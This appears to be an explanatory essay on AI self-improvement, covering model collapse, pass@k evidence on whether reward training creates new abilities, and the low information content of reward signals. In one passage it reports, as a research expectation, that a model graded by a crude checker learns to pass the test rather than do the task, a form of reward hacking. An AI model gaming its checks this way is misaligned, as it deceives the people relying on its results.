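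### A proof that was already in the axioms

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is a much larger example of this. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that computer checks also confirmed a shorter version of 76,000 lines.

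By the classical measures, the proof added almost no information. A short program could have found a proof by listing every possible text in order of length, running the checker on each, and stopping at the first that proved the hypothesis. That program contains little more than the checker and the statement to prove, so the Kolmogorov complexity of the first proof it finds is no larger than the program's length. Any proof from the standard axioms was already implicit in them, just as the table of best moves is implicit in the rules of noughts and crosses.

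But nobody could ever run the program. If the lines of the 76,000-line version average 40 characters, and each character is one of 50 symbols, there are more than 10^5,000,000 texts of that length. Mathematicians had looked for a proof for more than 160 years before Alpöge and Claude found one. If finding it counts as reshuffling, so does finding any other proof in mathematics, and the slogan gives no reason to expect a limit on what AI can do.

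The example shows that a model can produce an important result that nobody had written down for it to learn, though not that it can do so alone. Claude had learned from human mathematics, Lean checked whether the result was right, and Alpöge guided the approach until, in words that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Later models can also train on the proof and use its methods without having to rediscover them.

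### Copying a copy

So the theorems don't rule out a system improving by working things out. Whether training on its own output improves it depends on the training method, and one common method does nothing to encourage improvement.

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, considers a successor that learns only to match its predecessor's outputs. Ordinary training on text minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the data. Here the data come from the predecessor, so the ideal successor is an exact copy, with a divergence of zero. Any difference from the predecessor counts as an error, even one that brings the successor closer to the truth, so the training does not push the successor to improve on it.

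Suppose a model answers 17 × 24 with 408 in 60 per cent of attempts and with 398 in the rest. A successor trained on a very large number of those answers will give them in the same proportions. If it trains on only ten, the sample might contain seven 408s, or five, and the successor will reproduce that proportion. Over many generations of such small samples, the proportions drift until only one answer remains. The chance that it is the right one is 60 per cent, the same as the first model's accuracy. Reward training differs because the checker passes 408 and fails 398, which pushes the proportions towards 408.

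The wandering also destroys variety. In a later version of the paper, Zenil calculates that each generation loses on average 1/N of the remaining diversity, where N is the number of samples. Diversity can mean the chance that two random answers differ. With ten samples it halves in about seven generations, but with a million samples that takes nearly 700,000. Rare answers disappear much sooner. An answer that turns up once in a million attempts has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a million samples, and a successor trained on those samples would then have no examples from which to learn it. Model collapse is the name for this loss of variety and accuracy when models train repeatedly on their predecessors' output.

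The earlier version of Zenil's paper draws much larger conclusions. It says collapse is inevitable once the share of outside signal in the training data falls towards zero, and that increasingly autonomous systems must reach that point. It also uses Kant's distinction between analytic and synthetic judgements to argue that current models can recombine human knowledge but can't produce truly new concepts or laws.

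Zenil's later version makes a narrower and much better argument. It withdraws two formulations as too strong and changes its position on novelty. Kant is now only a historical analogy, and Zenil says he isn't suggesting that a neural network can't generate a novel proposition. His criterion is whether a proposed law or design survives a test whose outcome the model's own beliefs don't determine. He also treats self-play and proof checkers as outside the closed loop.

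The weak part of the earlier version was the inference that autonomy leads to collapse. Its definition of outside signal includes feedback from an environment and answers that an external checker has validated. A system could therefore work for years without human help and still receive plenty of outside signal, as long as it kept checking its proofs with Lean.

Keeping the original data also changes the result. In Zenil's idealised version, if a fixed share α of every training set is real data, the gap between the model and the real distribution shrinks by a factor of (1 − α) each round. With 10 per cent real data, only about 12 per cent of the gap remains after 20 rounds. At best, though, the model learns to imitate the human data perfectly. The equations contain no term for becoming better than the data, so they can't be used to predict whether a system with a good checker would.

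Real data can help even as its share of the training data falls towards zero. Suppose a model learns only the average of some measurements, starting with one batch of real ones. If each generation discards the old data and trains on a new batch of the same size from the current model, it adds the same amount of sampling error each time. After 99 such generations, the variance of the error is 100 times what it was at the start. If each generation instead adds its batch to all the earlier data, the second batch makes up half the total, the third makes up a third, and so on. The variance then grows only as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds about 1.65 times the original. Zenil's earlier argument gives a different result because all the synthetic data in it comes from the latest model, and earlier models' output isn't kept.

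Gwern says results on model collapse don't apply to any real training of language models, because nobody throws out all the real data and trains only on random samples. This seems right for the ordinary training of large models, but it is less reassuring about loops that developers have designed to run without outside data, some of which do get worse.

### Own output, a fixed checker and the world

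Closed-loop systems differ widely in how much they can improve, so the slogan that they only reshuffle what they already have is too broad. It best fits a system with nothing but its own output, but even that system can improve for a while. If a model gets a question right 60 per cent of the time, and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, a majority vote among nine attempts is right about 73 per cent of the time. Training on the winning answers then makes the model more accurate. But if the model starts at 40 per cent, the vote is right only about 27 per cent of the time, and training makes the model less accurate. The model has no way to determine which case applies.

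In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero, the method with a Challenger and a Solver, for 15 rounds on a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base. R-Zero treats the most frequent answer to each problem as the correct one. Accuracy on separate mathematics problems peaked at round 4 and began to decline at round 9. By the paper's measure, new learnable content had already run out at round 3. This is a single run of a small model, but it fits how majority voting works. Training first makes the model more consistent on problems it mostly gets right, and after that it can only reinforce the model's existing habits.

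Having the model judge its own work doesn't solve the problem if the judge changes too. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) describes a loop in which the judge's standards drifted even though the outputs it judged stayed the same. Each critique looked plausible, so nothing inside the loop revealed the decline. Fresh human data, feedback from an environment, or a fixed checker that doesn't depend on the current model can correct this.

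A fixed checker makes a large difference because it doesn't share the model's mistakes. With enough computing power, a system that has one can in principle discover anything the checker can confirm, from the best move in noughts and crosses to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It can't discover facts the checker can't test, so a system that relies on the proof checker Lean can't learn how a hidden coin landed. In some subjects there is also eventually nothing left to learn, as in a game for which the system already has a perfect table of moves. And if the checker only crudely measures what people want, for example by looking for certain words, Zenil expects the model to learn to pass the test at the expense of the substance.

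Training may still fail to deliver the improvement that a checker makes possible in principle. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) tested a loop on a small language for transforming text. An exact interpreter both generated the practice material and checked the programs that the model wrote, with no stronger model involved. The model became more reliable at finding rare programs, but the gains didn't accelerate, and it never got beyond what the base model could reach with many attempts. Information theory can't explain that ceiling, since the interpreter could have confirmed programs that the base model never wrote.

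A system that also observes the world can learn things that reasoning alone would not reveal, such as how a patient responded to a drug or whether a new chip overheats. Some of this information is already available. A comment in *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* notes that no AI has watched all 100,000 years of video on YouTube. Models in use receive more information, because people give them private documents and new problems. Gwern points out that their answers can then carry information that the developers never had. The inequality still applies to each observation, but it sets no fixed limit on the total because new observations keep arriving.

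Observation takes time, however, and this is true in AI research too. A training run is a computation, so its code, data and random choices largely determine how good the resulting model will be, but nobody knows a reliable shortcut for working that out in advance. A system that invents a new learning procedure usually has to run it at full scale to find out whether it works.

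## Does reward training create new abilities or bring out existing ones?

Information theory allows a model to improve by training on its own attempts, provided an independent checker grades them. This doesn't show whether the reward training that developers actually do takes a model beyond its base model's abilities. Researchers have tested this and disagree about the results. Some think reward training only makes a model more likely to use abilities it had already learned from text, which they call elicitation or sharpening. Others think it can teach a model to solve problems that the base model couldn't. If elicitation were all that reward training did, a self-improving system would eventually run out of hidden abilities to bring out.

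### What pass@k measures

Both sides rely on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. Ordinary accuracy is pass@1. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a base model solves a problem 2% of the time, its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 sampled answers is correct, is about 92%. Reward training that raises the success rate to 80% makes the model far more useful, but it may not give it a new ability, because 128 samples from the base model would probably have included a correct answer.

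| Chance of success per attempt | pass@8 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | almost 100% |
| 2% | 15% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 12% |
| One in a million | 0.0008% | 0.01% |

A model that succeeds once in a million attempts would need about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of producing one correct answer. The solution is still "already present" in the base model in the sense that the model could produce it, but the same is true of nearly every text, and a program that picked tokens at random would also produce the solution eventually.

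Training can raise a benchmark's pass@1 (the chance of solving a problem on the first attempt) while lowering its pass@128 (the chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts), because both are averages over many problems. For example, if a base model solves one problem on 30% of attempts and another on 2%, its pass@1 across the two is 16% and its pass@128 is 96%. If training changes those rates to 90% and 0.1%, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@128 falls to 56%.

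### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found roughly this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with reward-trained versions of the same models on mathematics, and ran similar comparisons on programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts.

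Some of those late successes could have been lucky guesses. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the models' reasoning on the hardest problems they had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model got the right answer to 25 of these, and its reasoning was sound at least once for 24. The trained model's reasoning was sound for 23 of 25. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where a wrong solution is very unlikely to pass every unit test by luck.

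By contrast, models distilled from a stronger model's written reasoning could solve problems that their base models couldn't solve even with many attempts. This kind of distillation doesn't help the strongest model in the world, because it has no stronger model to learn from.

Yue and colleagues won a best-paper runner-up award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Their conclusion applies only to the training methods of the time. They suggested that longer training, better exploration and tasks with many rounds of interaction might do more.

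In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found 29 GSM8K problems that a small base model got wrong when it always chose the most probable next token, but got right after reward training. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model, it solved all 29 at least once. Its average success rate on them was 23.5% per attempt, so none of the problems was near the limit of what it could do. The result is good evidence that training on easy material makes a model more reliable, but we can conclude very little from it about hard problems.

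Du and colleagues also found that much of an early gain can come from formatting. Their strict grader accepted only correct answers inside a particular wrapper. A short period of reward training raised another small model's strict accuracy from 5% to 17.5%, largely because the model used the wrapper in 53% of answers instead of 9%. The researchers then artificially strengthened a few patterns of internal activity in the original model, most of them linked to layout, and strict accuracy rose to 19.2% without any training.

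### What an opening word can do

If a base model already has an ability, a small nudge might be enough to bring it out. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) supplied the first two tokens of each answer and let the base model write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, an open model, the opening was a full stop with two line breaks, followed by "Okay". Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, rose from 42% to 78%, while the reward-trained version scored 75%. Starting with "Alright," raised the accuracy of a larger model, Qwen3-14B, from 72% to 87%. Reward training had itself made these openings much more common, raising the probability of Olmo's from 14% to 65%.

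The effect came from the training text. Late in Olmo's text training, the data included synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning, 83% of which began with "Okay". Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a version of that text and retrained the model from an earlier point. Before the change, opening with "Chicken" had led the model to make up a problem about chicken nuggets. After it, accuracy with that opening rose from 2.4% to 37.2%, about the same as with "Okay" in the retrained model.

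This is the most persuasive evidence for elicitation, but it also makes "already in the base model" harder to interpret. Synthetic examples are the output of earlier models. If those models learned to reason that way through reward training, then the ability that seems to already exist in Olmo originally came from earlier reward training.

An opening word helps less on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used 120 AIME problems on which reward training had raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10% to 19.3%. Making the base model begin with "Alright" raised its accuracy to 13.2%, providing about a third of that gain. They then ran the base and trained models side by side, using the trained model's choice wherever the two favoured different next tokens and the base model's everywhere else. The trained model chose only about 4% of the tokens,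 but accuracy reached 18.4%, recovering 90% of the gain.

Four per cent of an answer averaging about 6,200 tokens is roughly 250 choices, all made by the trained model. When the researchers kept the same opening but used the base model's most likely token at the points of disagreement, accuracy was only 14.7%. Inserting words such as "Wait" by a fixed rule didn't reproduce the benefit either. The base model could evidently carry out most of the reasoning, but it rarely made the choices that led to the right answer. Learning to make those choices is a real change, even if the base model could have written every sentence that follows from them.

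### Looking inside the model

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for new abilities in the internal activity of a model with a billion weights across 13 stages of reward training. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is reward training with an automatic checker.) They planted arithmetic mistakes in correct solutions and trained a simple classifier to detect them from the model's internal activity. The model got better at answering, but its internal activity did not distinguish mistakes any more clearly. The classifier scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at every stage, with no upward trend, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

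Bangera and Gupta's behavioural results support the sharpening view less than their paper's title implies. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, whereas Yue and colleagues had seen it fall. Bangera and Gupta take the high pass@256 as proof that the model already had the knowledge, which is fair for most of the problems. Existing knowledge can't explain the increase, but the increase amounts to only three of the 128 problems tested, which is too few to mean much.

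Two other studies of small models found that reward training rearranged what the models had already learned. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) concluded that reward training on noughts and crosses neither added nor removed information about the game's concepts, and only changed which of the model's internal features dominated. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that reward training produced far fewer features unique to the trained model than training on worked examples did.

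By contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) argues that reward training built some reasoning behaviours from scratch. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into thousands of simpler features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable thing. They found 13 features that were close to zero early in training and grew steadily until the end, and they interpret these as the new behaviours.

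That interpretation goes further than the evidence. The researchers fitted the autoencoder to the model at the end of training, so its features describe that version best. They also measured how strongly each feature responded to words associated with reasoning. One of the four features they describe responds to the phrase that introduces a final answer, and another to "we can write". A feature like that would look inactive in a model that rarely wrote the phrase, whether or not the model could reason. Du and colleagues made a fairer comparison by fitting one autoencoder to the base model and every later stage together, and they found mostly changes in formatting.

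### Longer training, combined skills and harder problems

The behavioural evidence for new ability is stronger. One argument is that the early experiments stopped too soon. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, argued that prolonged reward training expands the range of problems a model can solve. Du and colleagues also saw a benefit from longer training, on a small scale. When they restarted a run that seemed to have levelled off and trained for another 2,000 steps, accuracy measured without regard to formatting rose from 30% to 41%. They call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. But the model had only one attempt at each problem, so the result doesn't show that the base model couldn't have solved the extra problems given more attempts.

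Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that reward training can create new abilities by sharpening existing ones. They invented problems in four algebraic systems, described in ways that a model wouldn't have seen in its training text. They trained several models on 12,800 single-step calculations, then tested them on problems that needed two to five steps. Success on a long problem closely followed the product of the success rates on its individual steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, it gets five in a row right 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). Training that raises the rate per step to 70% would raise the five-step rate to 16.8%, about 70 times as high, without any practice on five-step problems.

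Wang and colleagues say the base model in the 0.24% case would never succeed in 128 attempts. The pass@k formula gives it a 27% chance of succeeding at least once, so the example is closer to elicitation than they suggest. The argument that training creates new abilities is much stronger for longer tasks. Suppose a programming job takes 200 steps and the model has a 95% chance of getting each one right. It will finish without a mistake about once in 28,000 attempts, and its pass@128 is 0.4%. At 99.5% per step, it finishes 37% of the time. The real difference would be smaller, because steps aren't independent and a model can detect and fix some mistakes. Even so, a system that goes from almost never completing a job to often completing it has, for its users' purposes, gained an ability.

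The researchers found that reward training can make some individual skills worse while raising the overall score, because it maximises the average.

A third approach is to select training problems by difficulty. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 256 answers to each training problem and ranked the problems by how many attempts the model needed to get one right. They picked ten problems that the model could barely solve and ten just out of its reach, trained it on worked solutions to those twenty, and then gave it ordinary reward training on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models, whereas ordinary reward training alone had lowered it by 0.5 points.

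This clearly expanded what the models could solve, but a separate teacher model wrote the worked solutions. Yue and colleagues had already found that a teacher can extend a model's range. The method shows that a few dozen well-chosen examples can help a model learn to solve problems on which reward training alone would make no progress, though it doesn't show that a model can do this by itself.

### The edge of competence

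These results conflict less than they seem. Outsiders usually can't check everything a commercial or open model was trained on, so it is hard to say whether an ability is new. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on artificial arithmetic stories that each needed two to ten operations. They then used reward training on copies of the model, with problems of different lengths. To rule out lucky guesses, they counted an answer as correct only if every step and the result were right.

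On problems of up to ten operations, reward training raised the success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) but never the success rate within 128 attempts (pass@128). The base model could already solve these problems with enough attempts, so training could only make it more reliable. Problems with 11 to 14 operations were slightly longer than those in the pretraining text, and the base model solved some of them within 128 attempts. Training on these problems raised pass@128 by as much as 42%. It also helped on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost always failed. Training directly on problems much longer than those in the pretraining text didn't bring the same gains.

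So reward training produced new ability only when the text training had left room for improvement and the practice problems were at what the paper calls the "edge of competence", where the model usually fails but occasionally succeeds. The mathematics models that Yue and colleagues compared had mostly practised on school and competition problems of a kind common on the web. On this account, the models had little room to improve, and their practice problems were not at the edge of their competence.

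In another experiment, reward training helped a model combine what it already knew into long solutions, but didn't supply knowledge it lacked. Zhang, Neubig and Yue tested the model on the same kind of arithmetic story problem in a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. If the text training data had included no simple examples from the new setting, or only 0.1%, reward training didn't help the model apply its skill there. With 1%, it did, even for problems with 20 operations.

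The study of sample difficulty found a similar pattern in a larger open model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training on problems that the model solved in some but not all of eight attempts raised its average over five benchmarks from 36.1% to 47.6%. Training only on problems it had failed all eight times left it at 35.5%. Problems that are too hard can make a model worse because the rare successes are often accidents. In one geometry problem, a model simply wrote "40", which happened to be right. When the researchers trained a smaller model on that problem alone, it learned to guess, and its average answer shrank from 511 tokens to 46 while its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 65% to 48%.

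### How far the results reach

The controlled study explains the conflict well, but its model had only 100 million weights and was trained only on artificial arithmetic. The largest model in the other experiments had 32 billion weights, and most of the tests were school or competition mathematics problems with one short answer. Today's best models are very different and work as agents on jobs that take a skilled person a day or more.

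Elicitation may explain more of a stronger base model's improvement on some tasks and less on others. A stronger model has less to gain on school mathematics, so elicitation should explain even more of the improvement there. Long jobs leave more room for reward training to add new abilities, because the web contains many finished programs but few complete records of the commands, failed tests and corrections that produced them. Small gains in the reliability of each step could also add up to a much better chance of finishing a long job.

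Pass@k is also much harder to use on such jobs, because running a day-long job 128 times for every task in a benchmark takes far more compute than sampling 128 answers to a school problem. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026 doesn't help to decide between the two views, because it doesn't show which of the abilities Claude used came from text and which came from rewards.

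A better test would start with problems that a large base model fails in all of, say, 10,000 attempts. Its true success rate on any one of them would almost certainly be below 0.03%. If reward training without worked solutions from outside made the model solve them regularly, "elicitation" would describe the result poorly. If large models trained for a long time on well-chosen problems still fell behind their base models when both were given many attempts at each problem, the sceptics' case would be much stronger.

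### Keeping a loop at the edge

The problems at the edge of a self-improving system's ability change as it improves. The model learns nothing from a group of attempts with identical scores, so if it solves a problem 2% of the time, only about 15% of groups of eight attempts are useful. At a 50% success rate, nearly every group is useful. At 98%, the share falls back to about 15%, and the model has almost nothing left to learn from the problem. At a one-in-a-million success rate, only about one group in 125,000 would be useful.

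Zhang, Neubig and Yue recommend practising on problems that the model fails at first but solves within k attempts, and retesting the whole pool as the model gets stronger. This takes a lot of sampling. Cai and colleagues ran their search with three random seeds, so gauging the difficulty of a single problem could take up to 768 attempts, and they repeated the search each round. Retesting can also find problems at the edge of the model's ability only if the pool still contains some. Once the model has mastered the hardest problems it can learn from, someone or something has to provide new ones.

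Some problems that are too hard for a model can be made easier without a teacher. The study of sample difficulty took problems that a model had failed eight times, put the known answer into the question, and asked for one of the numbers from the original question instead. Training on these reversed versions worked better than training on the originals. But this method needs a known answer, which an unsolved research problem doesn't have.

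Even if each round of reward training only makes existing skills more reliable, progress over many rounds need not hit a ceiling, as long as there are enough problems to train on. Suppose a hard problem needs three techniques, and a base model uses each of them correctly 2% of the time. It will combine all three about once in 125,000 attempts, which is too rare to learn from. But the model can practise each technique separately on easier problems. If that raises all three to 90%, it will solve the hard problem 73% of the time, and its solutions can go into the text that trains the next base model.

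This doesn't happen automatically, and R-Zero and the teacher-free loop with an exact interpreter both stopped improving at some point. The chain also breaks if a problem needs a technique that the model never uses. That technique has to come from new text, a teacher or an observation of the world. In AI research, a problem at the edge of the model's ability would be something like a change to a training method that the model sometimes gets right, and identifying those changes may take many training runs.

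## How much can reward training teach for a given amount of computing?

A loop that keeps finding problems at the edge of its ability will still improve slowly if reward training teaches it very little for the computing used. In text training, a model gets a correction after every token. In reward training with a pass-or-fail checker, it writes a whole attempt, often thousands of tokens long, and gets one result at the end. The calculation that reward training therefore provides much less information for the same computing is mostly right, but a small amount of the right information can change a model a lot.

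### One verdict per episode

The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the gap in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A token carries more information the harder it is to predict. For a model that knows nothing, a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 carries about 16 bits. Knowing how common each token is reduces that to about 11 bits, and for a model already trained on trillions of tokens, the next one carries about 3. As a check, Ord divided the storage in GPT-4's weights (roughly 3 × 10¹³ bits) by the number of tokens in its training text (roughly 10¹³), which also gives about 3 bits per token. OpenAI hasn't published either number, so the match may be partly luck.

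A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most 1 bit of information, however long the attempt. Ord took 10,000 tokens as a reasonable episode length for early reasoning models, because DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem in its first version and about 23,000 in a later one. At that length, the verdict provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than text training. For agents on long software tasks, he assumed a million tokens, which increases the gap to a factor of about 3 million. He summarizes the range as a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

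The 10,000-token assumption fits published training runs. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) limited their models' thinking to about 12,000 tokens in most experiments. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a run that started with a limit of 8,000 tokens and doubled it in stages to 128,000. The average attempt is shorter than these limits, but 10,000 tokens is the right order of magnitude for hard mathematics.

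The million-token figure is more of a guess. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, allowed OpenAI's o3 model 16 million tokens per task, input and output combined, and Ord assumed that about a million of them were output. Developers can also avoid such long episodes by splitting a job into parts that each have a checker. Still, agents now finish jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, so million-token episodes seem more plausible than they did in 2025.

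Counting tokens also makes reward training look slightly more efficient than it is. A model can process all the tokens of an existing document at once, but it has to write its own attempts one token at a time, which takes longer on the same hardware.

### Why the hardest problems teach least

Even 1 bit per episode is the best case. A verdict carries a full bit only if success and failure are equally likely. If the chance of success is p, the average information per episode is:

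H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit at a 50% success rate but about 0.011 bits at 0.1%, because a model that nearly always fails learns almost nothing from another failure.

| Chance of success | Average bits per episode | Episodes needed for 1 bit | Bits carried by one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 12 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 88 | 10 |
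| One in a million | 0.00002 | about 47,000 | 20 |

The rare successes in the last column each carry many bits but add little to the average. A success with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a one-in-a-million success carries about 20, compared with 1 for a fair coin toss. Because it happens about once in a million attempts, it adds only 0.00002 bits per attempt. A teacher who supplied the solution would deliver the same 20 bits in a single example, while a model that has to find the solution itself needs enough computing for about a million attempts.

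This is a big problem for a weak model. Suppose it starts with a success rate of one in 100,000, and each tenfold improvement takes the same number of bits. The first improvement would then use nearly nine-tenths of all the episodes. Developers avoid this by doing as much as possible with text training first, so that successes are already fairly common when reward training begins.

They also choose problems to keep the success rate in a useful range. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) uses the entropy formula to argue for steering training towards a 50% success rate. The rate doesn't have to be exact, since two passes out of eight still give 0.81 bits per attempt, and one out of eight gives 0.54. Microsoft AI samples a few attempts at each problem and drops the problem early if nearly all pass or nearly all fail. Khatri and colleagues permanently removed problems that the model solved at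 least 90% of the time, which improved the result they expected from very long training.

Filtering can't help with everything. Ord points out that to become more than 99% reliable, a model may have to practise tasks it already does well, and most of those attempts will succeed without teaching it much.

### Why so few bits can do so much

Reward training can improve a model more than the amount of information it provides would suggest. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-weight model, on mathematics problems for 200 steps, where a step is one round of sampling and updating. Each step used 8,192 attempts, so the model received up to 1.6 million verdicts. Counting one bit per verdict, text training at 3 bits per token provides as much information in about four novels. Yet the reward training made the model much better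 at mathematics and raised its success rate on BoxNet, a reasoning task outside the training set, from 3.8% to 9.9%.

This is probably because most of the information in text has little to do with any task a developer cares about, whereas the reward measures performance on the task itself. Learning to predict the exact wording of a forum comment uses up bits but doesn't help a model multiply. The verdict on an attempt at 17 × 24 is only 1 bit, but it records whether the model multiplied correctly.

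Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, explain how training separates this signal from the noise. Suppose some attempts at 17 × 24 split 24 into 20 and 4, while others guess. The attempts that split it pass more often, so over many attempts the training program pushes the model towards splitting. Some attempts begin with "Okay" and others with "Well". If the opening word doesn't affect the result, the pushes for and against it cancel out. A model that learns by copying a worked solution has no pass or fail results to compare, so it has to learn the opening word and the layout along with the arithmetic.

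They tested this by letting very little of the model change. They froze all 7.6 billion weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained 13 extra numbers, which take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Fixed random matrices spread the effects of these numbers through the network. Reward training raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K, the set of school word problems, from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers to copy worked solutions raised it to only 83%.

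The GSM8K gain may be smaller than it looks, because the untrained model scored 88% in another team's evaluation, which the paper also reports. The results on harder tests are more convincing. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the model averaged 40.3% without training, 53.2% with 196 numbers trained and 55.2% with every weight trained.

The number of bits limits how many alternatives the training can choose between, but not how much better the chosen one is. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of training with random rewards, notes that picking the best of eight training runs takes at most 3 bits, but a single bit is enough to choose between a perfect candidate and a poor one.

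This answer to Ord only works if the better alternative is close to what the model can already do. Thirteen numbers were enough because the frozen weights already encoded English and arithmetic. Those numbers hold 208 bits in total, too few to encode a language from scratch. Reward training can therefore make large improvements quickly, but only when it starts from a strong base model and stays close to that model's existing abilities.

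Experiments that vary the base model support this. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on human chess games, then on synthetic reasoning, and finally with rewards on chess puzzles. Models given more text training (here, recorded games) did better after the same amount of reward training and improved faster during it. A language model with a billion weights showed the same pattern in mathematics.

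Ord guesses instead that the shortage of information makes the skills learned through reward training deep but narrow. DeepMind's early Atari systems, for example, quickly became superhuman at the games they trained on, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Text training improved models at thousands of things nobody had planned for, and he expects fewer such unplanned gains from reward training.

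The evidence is mixed on whether gains from reward training carry over to other tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained two base models on the same mathematics problems and found that, on many tasks outside mathematics, one model improved while the other got worse. In Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), accuracy rose smoothly on tasks that the model hadn't seen in training, though the announcement doesn't say how different those tasks were. If Ord is right, a system could become excellent at the checkable parts of AI research while its other research skills lagged behind.

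### Ten thousand times more training

Ord's second argument, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, is based on how much models improved as developers added computing, rather than on counting bits. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME problems. One plotted accuracy against the amount of reward training, and the other plotted it against the computing the model used while answering, which increased mostly by thinking for longer.

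Using 100 times more computing at answer time raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reward training raised it from about 33% to 66%. Since reward training produced about half the gain for the same proportional increase, Ord concluded that matching the gain from 100 times more computing at answer time would take about 10,000 times more reward training.

His readings of the charts give a figure slightly lower than 10,000. At 33 points per hundredfold increase, a 60-point gain needs roughly 4,000 times more training. A later OpenAI chart combined o1 and o3 and showed accuracy on another version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. At that rate, a 60-point gain needs roughly 7,000 times more training. The 10,000 figure is therefore rounded up, but reward training still clearly needs more computing for the same gain.

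Ord found a similar pattern between models. With about ten times more reward training than o1, o3 needed a third as many tokens to reach the same score. GPT-5 also needed a third as many tokens to match o3's scores on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The GPT-5 result fits the pattern only if GPT-5 had ten times more reward training than o3, which Ord inferred and OpenAI hadn't confirmed.

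The evidence about reward training comes from one company's charts, and the only actual training curves are for AIME. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes this objection and adds that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. The evidence about answer-time computing is broader and includes Epoch AI's data on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the results of several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

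The early gains still took little extra computing, because developers had been using so little for reward training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much computing for reward training as for text training, according to Khatri and colleagues. Raising reward training from 1% to 10% of text training adds about 9% to the total computing. Once the two are equal, however, the next tenfold increase in reward training multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that by nearly ten. A chart from xAI suggested that the two were equal for its Grok 4 model in July 2025.

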